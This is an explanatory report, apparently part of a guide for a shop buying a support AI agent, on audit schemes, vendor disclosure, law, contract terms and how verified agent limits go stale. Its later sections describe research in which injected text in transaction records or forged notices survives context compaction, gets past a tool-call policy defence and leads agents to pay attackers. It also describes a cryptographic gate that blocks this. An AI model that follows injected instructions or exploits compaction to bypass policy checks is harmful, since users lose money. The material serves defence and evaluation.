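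NIST is still developing its guidance for agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies must now call "Super Intelligence". NIST proposes separate guidance for single agents and groups of agents, but the only outline it has released, in January 2026, is for predictive AI.

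Other parts of NIST's work are also at an early stage. In February, NIST (2026) described an initiative on agent standards that includes research on how agents prove their identity, as well as security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identity and permissions in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should make test reports easier to compare, but NIST does not yet have a finished standard for agents that a vendor could claim to meet.

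| Scheme | Who checks | What they examine | How often | Attacks on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | The vendor's general controls | Usually yearly | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | How the vendor manages AI | Usually yearly checks within a three-year cycle | Not required |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an auditor it has approved | The agents the vendor selects, and the controls around them | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Yes |
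| OWASP's agentic list | Nobody, unless the vendor hires someone | Whatever the vendor compares with the list | No schedule | Only if the vendor arranges them |
| NIST's agent overlays | Nobody yet | Security controls for agents, once NIST writes them | No schedule | Not yet known |

### What vendors disclose

Vendors publish far more about compliance than about tests of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2, for 25 agents, but no results from internal safety tests for 25 and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just its model.

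The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents, the group closest to the shop's, had the largest share of missing entries at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents.

A missing entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. The vendor may have tested the agent and may share the results privately with a customer. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it provides little information about small vendors of support agents. Still, a shop that relies on public documents will often be unable to check a declared limit.

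Companies use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. A buyer could not tell from HubSpot's compliance certifications whether a particular agent needs approval to act. Breeze requires approval for actions by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot also reports a penetration test by an outside firm, though Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results.

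### Legal duties

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to protect them against attackers who exploit their weaknesses. These duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for eight listed categories of use. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products, have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

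An agent that answers questions about parcels probably falls outside the eight high-risk categories. If the shop also used it to decide which customers could buy on credit, it would probably be high-risk. The shop might then take on the vendor's duties as well as its own, because a company that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use assumes the provider's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Even when a system is high-risk, a buyer should still ask for the evidence, because providers in most of the eight categories assess their own compliance.

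In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims about AI. In 2025 it settled a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. A vendor who advertises a read-only agent without checking what its credential allows could face a similar complaint. But the shop cannot sue under the FTC Act, and an FTC case usually comes after customers have relied on the claim.

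Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do not solve this problem either. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Those auditors will examine the company that trained the model, but they won't test the support agent, whose tools and credentials come from a different company.

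### What to put in the contract

A contract can turn a vague promise into one the shop can enforce. If the contract says only that the agent is "read-only", the parties may later argue about what that means. The vendor could instead warrant that the agent has one database credential, that its role can read the orders table and nothing else, and that no email leaves before a named group of employees has approved its exact text and recipient. A warranty gives the shop a claim for damages if the statement is false. It does not prevent the harm, and software contracts often cap what the vendor must pay.

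Audit rights let the shop check these statements while the contract runs. They could allow the shop to see a current list of the role's grants and the log of refused and approved emails, and to attack a test account with the same configuration as the live agent. Without audit rights, the vendor may refuse a test it allowed before the sale.

The contract should also require notice before the vendor changes the model, tools, connectors or approval settings. The shop needs enough time to test the new version, and a right to leave if the declared limits no longer hold. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting 30 days to update a flawed connector would leave the shop exposed in the meantime. The vendor could install such a fix at once and notify the shop the same day.

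The vendor cannot control some changes, such as a publisher's edit to a hosted tool or a model provider's change to a safeguard. Staufer and colleagues describe a business agent as the joint product of a platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. The vendor should therefore list its suppliers and say which of them have promised to give notice of changes.

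### How a verified limit stops being true

Suppose the shop tests the support agent in January and both limits hold. Any of the changes below could make that result out of date, even if the vendor's product page stays the same.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Hostile tickets that used to fail may now succeed | Attack results for the new model |
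| A tool's code or definition changes | The order lookup may now write data or send it elsewhere | The new definition, and the tool's answer to a forbidden request |
| Someone adds a connector | The agent may get a second credential or a new way to send data out | The complete set of tools and credentials |
| Someone turns on automatic approval | Emails may leave without review | The setting, and the mail server's log |
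| A long session exceeds the model's input limit | Text from a ticket may pass for an employee's instruction | The agent's behaviour after the software has shortened its history |

Evidence about the database role should last longest. A new model or a long session cannot give the role a write permission, so the January result holds until somebody changes the role or the database software, or gives the agent another credential. Evidence about how the model responds to hostile tickets may last only until the next update.

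Even quarterly tests leave long gaps. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, AIUC's next test will come about six and a half weeks later on average, and at most 13 weeks. With only a yearly audit, the average delay is six months. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had a successor about two months after its September tests, so a vendor who always used the latest version could have changed models between two quarterly tests.

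### When the agent's history is compressed

Of the five changes, a long session is the easiest to overlook because nobody changes any settings. When a session nears the model's input limit, the scaffold has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) showed that compaction can disable a defence that was working minutes earlier.

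One study examined Progent, which can write a policy for tool calls from the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. The software then compacts the session into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the scaffold inserts it as a message from the user. When Progent next writes a policy, it treats the summary as the user's request and permits the payment.

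Whether the policy changed depended on where the summary appeared in the conversation. When the researchers inserted 30 summaries as user messages, 21 of the new policies allowed something the old ones had not, and 16 named the attacker's account. When they supplied the same kind of summary as a tool result, none of 28 policies changed. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded.

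After compaction, Progent gave almost no protection in the main test. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it. GPT-4o mini, an old model, both ran the agent and wrote the summaries. Newer models wrote safer summaries when the attacker's text was an obvious instruction. They marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details.

Those models did much worse when the attacker wrote plain data. In another test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number but gave the agent no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with GPT-5.5, while policies based on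 the user's own messages never allowed one. An agent acting under the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a policy allows a payment to an account from a genuine notice, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one to an account from a forged notice. If the system sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it, then

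$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the text it reads in the two cases. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If an attacker copies the style of genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system must accept the forgery as often as the real thing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about uncheckable claims has the same structure.

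Fei and colleagues therefore keep the user's messages separate from the summary. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the original text through every compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, a gate checks that all the user's messages are present, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent is not allowed to make any tool calls. The agent itself can still read the summary to continue its work.

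With the gate in place and the agent reading the summary, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs, compared with seven without the gate. The agent also completed more of the user's tasks, 13 instead of 9. Eight attacks designed to get around the gate failed, and each check took less than half a millisecond. These results are promising, but they come from replayed benchmark sessions, not a product in daily use. The gate also cannot help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives.

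Another reason for caution about the main result is that the researchers made Progent write a new policy for every request, although it normally writes its first policy once per session. They did this because an agent with a fixed policy completed 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy each time. A vendor who keeps a fixed policy avoids this failure but gets a much less useful agent.

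Since 15 October 2026, the model that reviews actions in Codex has treated summaries as the assistant's words rather than the user's. In a test with a tampered summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker and the new version approved none. The researchers' imitation of this fix still failed when an attacker could replay old messages through a file the agent could edit.

An employee of the shop might work through dozens of tickets in one session. A ticket could contain the line "Reply address for this order", followed by the attacker's address. After compaction, that line might look like something the employee had said. The risk disappears if ordinary code takes the address from the customer's account record. Starting a new session for each ticket would also help. A red team that tests one short ticket at a time will never trigger compaction, so the shop should ask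 whether the vendor has tested long sessions.

### Rechecking and logging

The Frontier Model Forum recommends continuously reassessing safeguards as agents become more capable, but does not set an interval. It also recommends audit logs that help investigate incidents. It makes sense for the shop to repeat the quick checks often and the more laborious ones after a relevant change. A program could compare the database grants, tool definitions and approval settings with the approved versions every day. A new model or connector should trigger a new round of test attacks before the agent handles real tickets again.

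*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that organisations monitor agents for unexpected activity, check that the monitors themselves work, keep evidence, and verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The guide is mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a support agent that an attacker hijacked through a ticket. The shop should still follow these steps, because it will need the evidence whoever caused the problem.

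For each ticket, the log should record the model version, the tools available, the approval settings, every attempted tool call (including refused ones) and whether the software had compacted the session. If an email later turns out to contain Ben's address, the shop can find the other tickets handled under the same configuration. The database and mail server should keep their own logs where the agent cannot edit them. These logs will contain customers' personal data, so the shop has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.
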